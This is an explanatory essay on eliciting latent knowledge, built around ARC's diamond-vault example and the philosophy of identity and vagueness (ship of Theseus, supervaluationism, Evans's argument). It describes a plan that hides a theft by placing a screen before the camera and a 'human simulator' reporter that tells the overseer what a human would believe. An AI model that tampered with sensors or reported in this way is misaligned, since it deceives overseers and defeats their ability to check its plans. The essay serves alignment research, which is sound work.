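# When an overseer's narrow questions to an AI have no determinate answer

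## What narrow questions are and why they are supposed to have clear answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things the person asking cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on making advanced AI safe. The problem arises for an overseer, the human who questions an AI and decides whether to accept its plan. An overseer who cannot follow a complicated plan step by step can still look at its outcome, but mostly through cameras and other sensors, which the plan may interfere with. The overseer could get around this by asking the AI what really happened, if the AI answered honestly.

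ARC considered only simple questions about events a human would recognise, such as whether an object is still where its owner left it, and assumed that anyone who knew everything that had happened would know the right answer. This assumption usually seems safe, but people can know everything that happened to an object and still disagree about whether it is the same object. An AI that describes the world in unfamiliar terms may find plans that produce more such objects than ordinary life does.

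### The diamond and the camera

ARC's example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators. Its owner watches the room through a camera but doesn't know how to use the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them instead. The core of the AI is a learned model called the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts the footage that would follow. People rate some of these forecasts, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast the second model rates highly. Some of the sequences are simple enough for a person to understand, but many aren't.

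Suppose that one of the incomprehensible sequences ends with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a screen in front of the camera that shows it still on its pedestal. The predicted footage looks ideal, so the plan scores as well as one that actually protects the diamond. More cameras would make the trick harder. Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding them, but they call success by that route "at best an empirical contingency", since a sufficiently elaborate plan might fool every camera.

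They are hopeful because the predictor got the footage right. In the plan, the diamond goes out of the door, so the predictor could hardly have forecast a steady picture of it unless the screen figured somewhere in its calculation. In that sense the predictor "knows" that the picture is false. They therefore propose adding a reporter, a component that draws on the predictor's internal state and that developers train to answer the overseer's questions. If the overseer asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, a good reporter answers no.

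The training could produce either of two very different reporters. Christiano and colleagues describe them with Bayes nets, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. As a simplification, they assume the predictor works by inference in one such graph and a human understands the world through another.

The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into the human's terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, recording what occupies that point, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the human's values matches its position, and answers from that. With the screen up and the diamond in the pack, it answers no. The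 human simulator instead uses only the early footage, the actions and the forecast, works out what a human would conclude from them, and answers yes.

During training, nobody can tell these two apart. Developers can only label cases they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and in those cases a human's conclusion matches what happened. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels even better than the alternative because it reproduces those mistakes.

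Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every shift in its environment. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. That result covers methods that grade only an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that look at the model's internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the distinction from the vault example to language models. It proposes varying the quality of oversight that a model is told to expect during training, so that developers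 can later get the answers that suit an ideal evaluator when they use the model.

All of this assumes that "no" is the right answer, which nobody would dispute when the diamond is in a thief's bag.

### What ARC means by narrow

Christiano and colleagues use "narrow elicitation" to mean getting answers to questions that are "already meaningful to the human", in cases where anyone who understood what had happened could not doubt the right answer. This excludes disputes about definitions and the job of explaining new concepts to the overseer. They accept that important things may happen that no human would know how to ask about. ARC kept the restriction when it offered prizes for ELK proposals in early 2022, asking for honest answers to "straightforward" questions.

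ARC expects narrow questions to have clear answers mostly because their subject matter is ordinary. People understand what it means for a camera to show, or fail to show, what is in the room. The questions are about the outside world, so nobody has to judge what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is lying. The question can also be simple even when the plan is complicated. A human who could never follow the events leading up to the theft can still understand that the diamond is gone. ARC's case depends mostly on this last point, which holds for thefts because an outcome can be much easier to describe than how it came about. But it doesn't show that every hard-to-follow plan has an outcome that is easy to describe.

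ARC also has a methodological reason for requiring clear answers. It runs its research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training a reporter and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable world in which that training goes wrong. If the breaker could win with a puzzle about the meaning of "diamond", every proposal would fail and researchers would learn little from the failures. So the breaker has to establish three things.

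1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how humans would answer more or less any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
2. The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete, and that the situation is a central example of, say, tampering. A borderline case, in which people could know all the facts and still not have settled whether the word applies, won't do.
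3. The model knows that its answer is wrong. The most telling sign is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event occurred.

A human simulator in the SmartVault meets all of these. The predictor can forecast how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room". The diamond is plainly gone, and the forecast footage depends on the screen that hides its absence.

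ARC offers no formal definition of knowledge for the last condition. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues list signs that together would make it hard to deny that a model knows a fact: the fact has observable effects that humans roughly understand, some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and this correlation helps the model do its task better. They do not treat these signs as necessary conditions, and for now they leave the decision to human judgement.

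The same appendix makes the requirement of an unambiguous answer stricter in two ways. The difference between the right and wrong answers must be larger than any ambiguity in the definition of what the question is about. The interpretation must also be straightforward "in the context of input x", where x is the particular situation, as well as in the relevant training examples. Whether a question is narrow therefore depends on the situation as well as the wording. "Is the diamond in the room?" is narrow if a thief has run off with the diamond or if nobody has touched it. It may not be narrow if someone has exchanged the diamond's carbon atoms for new ones over many years, which a footnote mentions as a non-central example of robbery.

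Narrowness is thus partly a rule about which failures count. A strange answer about the slow exchange of atoms would not make a reporter fail ELK as ARC poses it. That seems fair for a research game, because the training methods ARC examined already fail on the easy cases. The rule involves an uncertain claim about the world only when ARC adds that narrow answers may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

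### One question, many situations

The word "narrow" is easy to misread, because ARC also considered limiting how much the AI is asked. Christiano and colleagues discuss training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even fixing "a single precise question" and training a reporter to answer only that. A human simulator needs a general model of human inference even to answer one question, whereas a direct translator needs only the concepts that the question involves. A training method that penalises complexity might therefore favour the translator. Developers could also use one trustworthy reporter to help constrain a general-purpose reporter, by requiring the two to agree.

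They don't think this works in the worst case, because the complexity of translation grows with the predictor, while the complexity of imitating a human depends only on the human. For example, if the predictor represents rigid bodies, a fairly short translator can answer how many people are in the room. If the predictor also represents molecules beneath the bodies, atoms beneath the molecules and fields beneath the atoms, each layer may lengthen the translation, until imitating a human is simpler even for this one question. (They grant that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity.) A penalty on computation time meets a similar obstacle, since a translator for a predictor with 10<sup>13</sup> variables may have to consult a great many of them for almost any answer. They are more hopeful here, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor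 has already done.

The economic argument, whether or not it holds, concerns whether training will find an honest reporter. Asking fewer questions does not help settle what an honest reporter should say in a doubtful case. A developer who asks only "Is the diamond in the room?" must still ask it about every plan the search turns up. If a plan replaces the diamond's atoms, the question is as unclear on its own as it would be in a list of ten thousand. Conversely, an overseer could ask ten thousand questions about the theft, from the position of the screen to the contents of the thief's bag, and get a clear answer to each.

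Cutting the list may even do harm, because an overseer with a single question cannot ask a second one to find out what is odd about the case.

### When the AI divides up the world differently

In this field, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or an AI uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the AI's ontology does not correspond to the overseer's.

ARC raises mismatch late in its argument, after several attempts to solve ELK with better training data. In one of these, imitative generalization, humans change their picture of the world in whatever way best predicts the footage, so that they can label cases they couldn't understand before. Ideally they would learn something new, such as the physics of transistors, and keep their notions of diamond and robber. But the most predictive picture might contain no diamonds or robbers, and a human who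 adopted it could label only the footage itself. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In the textbook example of a mismatch between human and AI concepts, humans think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms and empty space. In another, humans use the standard model of particle physics and the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful to think with but not very likely to come true. The AI's concepts could also be higher-level than ours. For example, it might make long-term predictions from principles about memes and societies that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about a mismatch that is hard to describe, where the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and a human might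 not even recognise them as concepts. The AI might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about particular things, or reason directly from a mess of correlations with no hierarchy. As evidence that this could happen, they cite the large language models of 2021, in which people could recognise some structures and computations but could not understand many others.

A mismatch alone does not make a question indeterminate. The predictor that tracks every point in space has no variable for the diamond's location, but a simple procedure can still extract a definite answer about where the diamond is. In a messier predictor, the procedure might be extremely long and the answer just as definite. Most of the ARC report is about answers that are hard to extract, which is a different problem from answers that don't exist.

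In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues discuss the functions that translate the predictor's variables into the human's. They admit to having no precise way to say what these functions should do "or even why we should expect them to exist". Their rough idea is that both models predict well because each corresponds to reality, so a translator can in effect go from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the human's. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *ARC's first technical report* objects that human predictions are almost never nearly as good as the predictor's, even for typical actions, and that it isn't clear in what sense they are good beyond some sort of calibration. If a concept's link to reality depends on successful prediction, the link may be weak in situations where humans predict badly. Plans beyond human understanding are likely to lead to such situations.

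An analogy supports the idea. Suppose the aliens who simulate our universe gave us its code, along with the renderer that turns it into video of our lives. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. Given the code, Christiano and colleagues suggest, people might match its parts to everyday things in a few years, and the true match could be obvious once found. That seems plausible for chairs and people in ordinary conditions. ARC leaves the other cases for later, planning first to solve those in which the translator's proper behaviour is clear and then to look for ones in which it isn't.

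The mathematics of Friedl and colleagues has a gap at the same spot, which they point out themselves. Write $M^A$ for the agent's own causal model of the world and $o$ for what it observes. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if the agent's model makes no other value more probable:

$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}.$$

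The inequality is meaningful only if $Y$ is a variable in $M^A$. They ensure this by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the true model, and that every question picks out one variable in a language the developers and the agent share. They note that without these assumptions it may be difficult even to define ELK, because it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about a variable that matches nothing in the answerer's model.

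### The older problem and its edge cases

Researchers had encountered ontology mismatch years earlier, while thinking about goals. The first account that ARC knows of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). For example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer determines what it should do.

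De Blanc also tested a remedy on a toy case, using a program that looks for the translation under which the old and new models best simulate each other. The agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes is four squares long, then discovers that the corridor has five. The program matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, so the goal survived. But it split the middle square of the new corridor almost evenly between the two middle squares of the old one. If the agent were standing on that square, a question about which of the old middle squares it was on would have two almost equally good answers.

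The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which de Blanc had written under its earlier name, made this part of its programme. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Nate Soares that is partly about how an agent could learn to achieve complex goals in a universe that contains the agent itself. The term "ontology identification" belongs to this tradition, as does the example of the diamond maximizer. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. It defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and diamond as carbon atoms each bound to exactly four others. Any precise definition would do, as long as the best way to satisfy it doesn't unexpectedly turn out to be making things we wouldn't regard as diamonds.

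The companion entry *ontology identification* considers programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. If their agent can only entertain universes made of classical atoms, it will explain quantum experiments by the simplest atomic story that fits, which is a giant computer, built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. It will then try to make diamonds in the world outside the computer. A more sensible agent would redefine its terms to suit the new physics, but it would then have to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The entry compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know all about the animal's brain and abilities and still have to decide how much it matters, so whoever redefines the word also settles a question of value. The phrase "any number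 of neutrons" in the crisp definition settles whether carbon-14 counts, but only by stipulation, because nothing in the older concept of carbon required that answer.

These authors had to deal with such cases because a maximiser needs a score for every state it might bring about, and its search will lead it to strange ones. Christiano and colleagues at ARC want good answers only in cases as straightforward as sensor tampering. They set aside the work of extending a partial translation to new territory, which they call the "other half" of ontology identification. An overseer who merely accepts or rejects plans may not need more than this. In a recent post, one of ARC's researchers still divides the work this way, favouring an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves the hard questions to the user's future self. The same researcher says that the most neglected part of the agenda is the question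 of what to align an AI to.

Edge cases can still arise after a research programme has set them aside. A search over plans that no human can follow has no particular tendency to keep the world in conditions where human words apply cleanly, and a reporter will have to say something about whatever plan the search finds. A question has a determinate answer when its meaning and the facts together fix that answer. Does a fixed question about an event that humans would recognise still have a determinate answer when the AI answering it represents the world in other terms?

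## A diamond replaced atom by atom

Slowly replacing a diamond's atoms is a useful first case because the overseer and the AI can agree about everything that happens. Both understand what a carbon atom is and what it means to swap one for another. So if the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" no longer has an answer, the cause isn't a bad translation between the AI's concepts and the overseer's.

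In their footnote, Christiano and colleagues contrast the slow exchange with a central example of undetectable robbery, in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one. Besides being slower, the exchange leaves a real diamond on the pedestal, and the footnote doesn't say where the old atoms go.

### At what point has the diamond gone?

A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> atoms, so the diamond contains

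$$\frac{0.2}{12} \times 6 \times 10^{23} \approx 10^{22} \text{ atoms.}$$

Ten years is about 3.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. A machine that replaces each atom once in that time has to exchange about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> atoms a second. That comes to about 55 micrograms a day, roughly the weight of a grain of sand. After a day the machine has replaced 0.03 per cent of the stone, after five weeks about 1 per cent, and after five years half.

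It's hard to believe that any single exchange turns the owner's diamond into a different one. But if none does, the stone is still the owner's diamond after 10<sup>22</sup> exchanges, when none of the original material is left. The same reasoning works backwards. If a stone with no original atoms is a different diamond, and restoring one old atom can't change that, then the stone was already a different diamond before the machine was switched on. This is a sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, in which many steps that each seem harmless lead to an absurd conclusion.

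### Four questions about one stone

The paradox affects some questions about the stone and leaves others alone. Suppose for now that the machine scatters the old atoms.

| Question | After one second | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a diamond on the pedestal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it the same diamond? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| How many of its original atoms does it hold? | All but 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Half | None |
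| Has anyone taken the diamond? | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Whether there is a diamond on the pedestal depends only on what is there at the time, which is always a carbon crystal with the right structure. The number of original atoms is just as definite. An overseer who asks "Does it hold its original atoms?" may have to say whether that means all, most or any of them, but the AI can then count. If the machine picked atoms at random and lost track of them, about 37 per cent of the originals would remain after 10<sup>22</sup> exchanges, and they would be harder to count, but their number would be no less definite. Counting assumes that the AI can follow an atom from one moment to the next, which is easy enough in a crystal because the atoms mostly stay in place.

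"Is it the same diamond?" can mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) distinguishes qualitative identity, which is exact resemblance, from numerical identity, which is being one thing rather than two. The new stone could resemble the old one exactly if the machine also matched its impurities. Natural diamonds usually contain a little nitrogen, typically around 160 parts per million, so this one might have more than 10<sup>18</sup> nitrogen atoms, and replacing them with carbon would leave a purer stone. An owner who asks whether it is the same diamond normally means numerical identity, so exact resemblance wouldn't be enough to make the answer yes.

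Some philosophers, including Peter Geach, think a question about numerical identity is incomplete until someone says what kind of thing it concerns. After ten years, the stone on the pedestal is not the same collection of atoms, but it may still be the same gem. The word "diamond" makes this distinction easy to overlook because it can name a material, like "gold", or a single object, like "statue". Someone who means the material will say that the owner's diamond is gone, while someone who means the gem may say that it is still there. The overseer can clear up this ambiguity by choosing a meaning, but choosing "gem" doesn't settle how much replacement a gem can survive.

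The question "Has anyone taken the diamond?" has the same uncertainty. It is also unclear because taking something usually means ending up with it. The slightly different question "Has anyone removed any part of the diamond?" has a clear answer, which is yes as soon as the first atom is removed, but the answer would also be yes if someone had only polished the stone.

### If the thief rebuilds the stone

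The ship of Theseus is the traditional version of the puzzle. Its keepers replace the planks one at a time until none of the old ones remain, and philosophers ask whether it is still the same ship. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes added a man who keeps the old planks and puts them back together in their original order. Similarly, a thief could collect the diamond's old atoms as they come out of the vault and build a second crystal from them, with each atom in the same place as before.

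Call the original diamond A, the stone on the pedestal after ten years B, and the thief's stone C. *The Ship of Theseus*, teaching notes from the University of Colorado, sets out the resulting contradiction. If an object survives gradual replacement, A is B. If an object goes where all its parts go, A is C. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so B is C. But B is in the vault and C is in the thief's workshop. Novy (2008), in *Metaphysics*, lists the possible verdicts: the original is the repaired object, the reassembled one, both, or neither. Hobbes found "both" absurd.

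Hobbes seems to have held that a material body becomes a different body when any part is added or removed. Applied to the diamond, this rule gives a precise answer. The original body ceases to exist at the first exchange, about 3 × 10<sup>-14</sup> seconds after the machine starts. But the rule also implies that nearly everything the overseer owns becomes a different thing from one moment to the next, so the answer would not help them detect theft.

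Choosing the thief's stone also raises the question of where the original was in the meantime, since after five years half of its atoms were on the pedestal and half were in the workshop. In *Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence*, Adriaenssen and Alma place Hobbes's ship in a dispute about whether an individual can go out of existence and come back. White denied that it could, and Hobbes used the ship to argue that it could. Adriaenssen and Alma doubt that Hobbes had a consistent case, but the idea isn't outlandish, since people say that a watch taken to pieces and reassembled by a repairer is the same watch.

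The thief now has a diamond containing every atom of the original, but the owner also has a diamond, which would sell for as much as before. While the old atoms were only a heap of carbon, few people would have called the heap the owner's diamond, so the stone on the pedestal was the only serious candidate. Rebuilding creates a second candidate without changing anything in the vault. If that affects which stone is the owner's, a reporter can't answer "Is the owner's diamond on the pedestal?" by examining only the pedestal and its history, because the answer also depends on what someone did with the old atoms afterwards, perhaps in another country.

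### If the gap is in the words

What an honest reporter should say depends on why the answer is unclear. In *The Logic for Metaphysical Conceptions of Vagueness*, Pelletier mentions three possible sources of vagueness: language, a lack of knowledge, and the world itself.

Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) gives the classic account of the first kind. Fine calls vagueness a "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates it with an invented word, "nice". A number is nice if it is greater than 15, and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition leaves open whether 14 is nice, and nobody could settle the question by learning more about 14.

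In Fine's theory, supervaluationism, a vague expression can be made completely precise in different ways, called sharpenings. An acceptable sharpening must agree with ordinary use in the clear cases. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. One sharpening of "the same diamond" might require 90 per cent of the original atoms. Another might require half, and a third only that the stone change gradually and stay in one piece. After one second the stone passes all these tests, so an honest reporter says yes. After five years it fails the 90 per cent test but passes the others. The reporter should then say that the meaning of the question doesn't settle the answer, and ideally explain what the answer depends on.

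The theory still gives definite answers to some questions about unclear cases. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. It is indefinite whether the blob is pink and indefinite whether it is red, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening makes it both. Similarly, it may be unclear whether the owner has the original diamond and unclear whether the thief does, but they don't both have it. A reporter that treated "unclear" as a third truth value, and assumed that two unclear statements always make an unclear conjunction, would wrongly answer that it is unclear whether they both have it.

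Other answers would sound evasive. Suppose the overseer decides that a stone with none of its original atoms is definitely not the original diamond. On every sharpening, some exchange now ends the original, so it is true that one exchange ended it. But the exchange differs from one sharpening to another, so it is not true of any particular exchange that it ended the diamond. An honest reporter would answer yes to "Did a single exchange end the diamond?" and then have no answer to "Which one?" Fine concedes that classical logic can be counter-intuitive when applied to vague sentences. The theory does at least explain what is wrong with the sorites argument, which falsely assumes that if the diamond has survived so far, it will always survive the next exchange.

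Letting the reporter answer "unclear" doesn't remove every boundary problem either. Fine notes that a man with slightly fewer hairs than a borderline case of baldness may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Similarly, the diamond is clearly the same one after a second, and it is unclear whether it is the same one after five years. A reporter limited to "yes", "no" and "unclear" has to switch from "yes" to "unclear" at some point in between, but no day is obviously the right one.

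Vagueness in the name "the diamond" is less troublesome. Heagren describes supervaluationist treatments of names, which locate the vagueness in the relation between a name and the things it might refer to. *Many Almost One* discusses an extreme example, Geach's paradox of the 1,001 cats. A cat with a thousand hairs sits alone on a mat, and the cat minus any one hair seems to qualify as a cat just as well as the whole animal does. But every candidate is on the mat, so "The cat is on the mat" is true whichever one the name refers to. A diamond with a loose atom at its surface presents the same choice, which makes no difference in an ordinary theft. If a thief has taken the diamond a mile away, every candidate is a mile away too. This is why ARC's narrow questions don't need perfectly precise words.

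One objection to Fine's picture is that people don't treat borderline cases as gaps in a definition. *Vagueness, response dependence and rule following* (2005) discusses an invented word, "dommal", for which speakers have one sufficient condition and one necessary condition. Cats meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so a competent speaker would decline to say whether a cat is a dommal. But competent speakers asked about a borderline bald man tend to have weak opinions that conflict with one another's and change over time.

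If people who knew all the facts labelled footage of the half-replaced diamond, some would probably say that it was the same diamond and others that it wasn't. A reporter trained to imitate them would learn this pattern of disagreement rather than learning that the question has no settled answer. To cope with imperfect labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative. Neither "yes" nor "no" is unambiguously worse for the half-replaced diamond, so the rule avoids penalising a defensible answer but doesn't constrain how the reporter chooses between the two.

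Fine later abandoned supervaluationism for the view that vagueness applies to a range of cases, not to a single case. A reporter that followed this view could answer that there is no sharp division between the old diamond and a new one over the ten years, but it couldn't call the stone on a particular day, taken alone, indeterminate.

### If there is a hidden fact

Epistemicists think vagueness is a kind of ignorance. According to Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, there is a last exchange that the original diamond survives, though nobody can find out which one. Every clear statement about the diamond is therefore true or false, and ordinary logic needs no adjustment.

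It is hard to explain how the loose everyday use of "same diamond" could pick out one exchange among 10<sup>22</sup>. Williamson replies that meaning depends on use in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. This also explains why no one knows where the boundary is. Knowledge requires a margin for error, but the boundary would have fallen elsewhere if people had used the words slightly differently, so someone who guessed its position correctly would only have been lucky.

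The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls something an absolute borderline case if no possible method of inquiry could settle it. Its example is a boy who might be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and consult charts of weight for height, but if none of these methods settles the question, people begin to suspect that the problem is the concept of obesity and not their measurements. Charles Sanders Peirce, whose definition of vagueness the encyclopedia also discusses, held that there is no fact of the matter in such cases. An epistemicist can agree that inquiry will never settle whether the boy is obese and still insist that he either is or isn't.

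An honest reporter should then say that there is a right answer but that it doesn't know it. It might add a probability. A powerful AI could know far more than any person about how people use "same diamond", which might shrink the range of cases it couldn't judge, but it is hard to see how it would locate the boundary to within one atom.

What honesty means here depends partly on whether epistemicism or supervaluationism is right. If epistemicism is right, there is a hidden fact about whether the diamond is the same. The definition of an honest answer that Friedl and colleagues use then applies, and a reporter that is 51 per cent confident that the diamond is the same must say yes if it has to answer yes or no. If Fine's earlier, supervaluationist account is right, there is no settled fact about whether the half-replaced diamond is the same, and so no fact for the reporter's probabilities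 to describe.

Under epistemicism, a narrow question can have a determinate answer and still fail ARC's test. The facts and the meaning of "same diamond" would fix an answer for the half-replaced stone, but that answer wouldn't be clear to someone who knew everything that had happened to the atoms.

### If the stone itself is indeterminate

Perhaps the diamond itself has no definite boundary between surviving and ceasing to exist, and the indeterminacy comes from neither our words nor our ignorance. Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, argues in a single page against objects being vague in this way. Let *a* be the original diamond and *b* the stone on the pedestal after five years. Write ∇ for "it is indeterminate whether", and $\hat{x}[\ldots]$ for the property of being an *x* that meets the condition in the brackets. The argument runs as follows.

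1. $\nabla(a=b)$. Assume that it is indeterminate whether the original diamond is the stone on the pedestal.
2. $\hat{x}[\nabla(x=a)]\,b$. The stone on the pedestal therefore has a certain property: it is indeterminate whether it is the original diamond.
3. $\neg\nabla(a=a)$. It is not indeterminate whether the original diamond is itself.
4. $\neg\hat{x}[\nabla(x=a)]\,a$. The original diamond therefore lacks that property.
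5. $\neg(a=b)$. Identical things have all the same properties, a principle called Leibniz's Law. So the original diamond is not the stone on the pedestal.

If the argument works, a reporter that says of the stone itself that its identity is indeterminate would have to conclude that the answer is no.

The last step of Evans's argument has a gap. His conclusion, "*a* is not *b*", contradicts his assumption, "it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*", only if whatever is distinct is determinately distinct. Heck (1998), in *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, considers how Evans might fill the gap. The simplest way is to assume that whatever is the case is determinately the case. But then every statement is determinate, since either it or its negation holds, and the argument no longer has anything to do with identity. Evans mentions another way, which is to use S5, a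 strong modal logic in which anything indeterminate is determinately indeterminate. Heck replies that S5 rules out borderline cases of borderline cases, and that a believer in vague objects has no reason to accept it.

The step from the first line to the second is also open to question. In letters written soon after the article came out, David Lewis complained that many readers had missed the argument's purpose. According to the University of Manchester's notes on those letters, Lewis took the argument to support the view that vagueness comes from language. If "the original diamond" doesn't refer to one thing in particular, the first line doesn't ascribe a property to any one thing, so the second line doesn't follow. A supervaluationist can therefore accept that the identity statement is indeterminate and reject the second line. Someone who thinks that both names refer definitely, and that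 the objects themselves are vague, can't object in this way. *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* describes a rival interpretation, on which Evans deliberately built a fallacy that believers in vague objects would be unable to diagnose.

Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, defends vague objects by rejecting the use of Leibniz's Law. Priest thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who denies that there are vague objects, since Mount Everest has no exact edge. In Priest's model, a vague object has a precise counterpart on each way of making things precise, or "sharpening". The original diamond and the stone on the pedestal might have the same counterpart on one sharpening and different counterparts on another. It is then indeterminate whether they are identical, but it doesn't follow that they are distinct. Two names can stand for the same thing on one sharpening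 without being interchangeable after "it is indeterminate whether", because indeterminacy also depends on the other sharpenings. Williams (2008), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, instead tries to preserve vague identity by arguing that vagueness in the world can make it indeterminate what a name refers to.

These replies show that logic alone doesn't rule out vague objects, but they don't show that any exist. If the diamond is a vague object, an honest reporter should still answer "unclear", but the reason would be the stone itself rather than the overseer's choice of words.

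That difference matters less to the overseer than to the philosophers. Fine observes that "an appropriate linguistic decision" can close a gap in meaning. The overseer could decide, for example, that a diamond remains the same diamond as long as it keeps at least half its original atoms. The reporter would then answer yes for about five years and no afterwards. A believer in vague objects might say that this replaces the original question with a new one, but the overseer would still have a usable answer.

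The harder part is choosing the right rule before seeing the plan. An overseer who chose the 50 per cent rule would get a truthful yes about a plan that removed 49 per cent of the diamond, yet might care very much about the removal. Choosing a rule afterwards is no easier, because the overseer first has to learn that someone is exchanging the atoms. Asking why the stone looks the same as yesterday could reveal the exchange, even if nobody ever settles whether it is the same diamond.

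## A chair swapped for an identical one

ARC used a chair as an example to examine the question of why something looks the same. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world in terms of fundamental fields, which change constantly, while its overseer thinks in terms of solid objects that stay the same. At 7:06 pm, the overseer asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. Everything in the AI's model has changed at least slightly since 7:05, so an overly literal AI might say no.

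If nobody has touched the chair, ARC thinks the AI ought to say it is the same chair, even if the AI has no variable that stands for the chair. In the overseer's picture of the room, "being the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks practically identical to the chair at 7:05. Something in the fields presumably explains this too, such as a pattern that holds its shape, and a good translator would translate it as "the same chair".

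Now suppose that someone secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with another chosen to look like it. This is a different chair, so the answer to the overseer's question is no. ARC is more interested in the claim that the chair has been there the whole time and "looks the same because nothing has happened to it". That claim is plainly wrong, because the chair looks the same only because someone picked a good match. If they had picked a red one, the overseer would have noticed. The claim would still be wrong if the swap relied on principles that the overseer could never understand.

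In the last version, someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. As with the diamond, it is unclear whether the result is the same chair. But it is still plainly false that nothing has happened to the chair.

### From "same" to "why"

The explanation is false however people define "same". Someone who thinks a chair can survive having all its pieces replaced has to reject it, and so does someone who thinks the original chair is gone. The overseer can therefore leave the word vague and ask why the chair looks as it did before. ARC treats the ship of Theseus in the same way. After many years of repairs, the ship looks much as it used to because people who replace planks tend to choose similar ones. ARC doesn't much care whether it is the same ship, but does care whether this or something else explains its appearance.

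The AI doesn't have to explain in full what happened. If a swap involves technology the overseer has no words for, ARC would accept the answer that the chair looks the same by chance, or for reasons beyond the overseer's understanding. But the AI mustn't give the ordinary explanation when it is false. This makes translation easier, because the translator has to recognise only one familiar explanation rather than a limitless number of strange ones.

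"Nothing has happened to it" isn't perfectly precise either. Air molecules hit the chair, its varnish ages, and in the AI's model something is always happening to it. The overseer means that nothing relevant has happened, which is debatable for some chairs. If someone has replaced one screw, the screw looks the same because they chose a matching one, and the rest of the chair looks the same because nobody touched it. But the reporter can give both explanations. It doesn't have to reduce them to a yes or a no, which caused the trouble with "Is it the same chair?"

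Asking why the diamond looks the same also gives an earlier warning than asking whether it is the same diamond. One second after the machine starts to exchange the diamond's atoms, the stone is clearly still the same one, so a truthful answer about its identity would reassure the owner. But the machine has already replaced about three in every billion atoms, so a complete answer about why the stone looks the same would mention the machine years before anyone could reasonably doubt the stone's identity. However, a reporter that simplified its explanation would leave out such a small fraction.

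### Looking for the reason inside the predictor

A better question doesn't help much if the reporter is a human simulator. A person who watched footage of an unchanged chair would conclude that nothing had happened to it, so the human simulator gives the same answer. ARC therefore looked for a way to check the explanation against the predictor's internal workings. Christiano described the approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. By then ARC had spent most of a year on it and had already named the search for "reasons" behind consistent observations as its top candidate for solving ELK.

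Mechanistic anomaly detection works as follows.

1. Developers collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. They look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts such a specific pattern in these cases. Millions of pixels make up a picture of a diamond, several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it hardly changes from one frame to the next.
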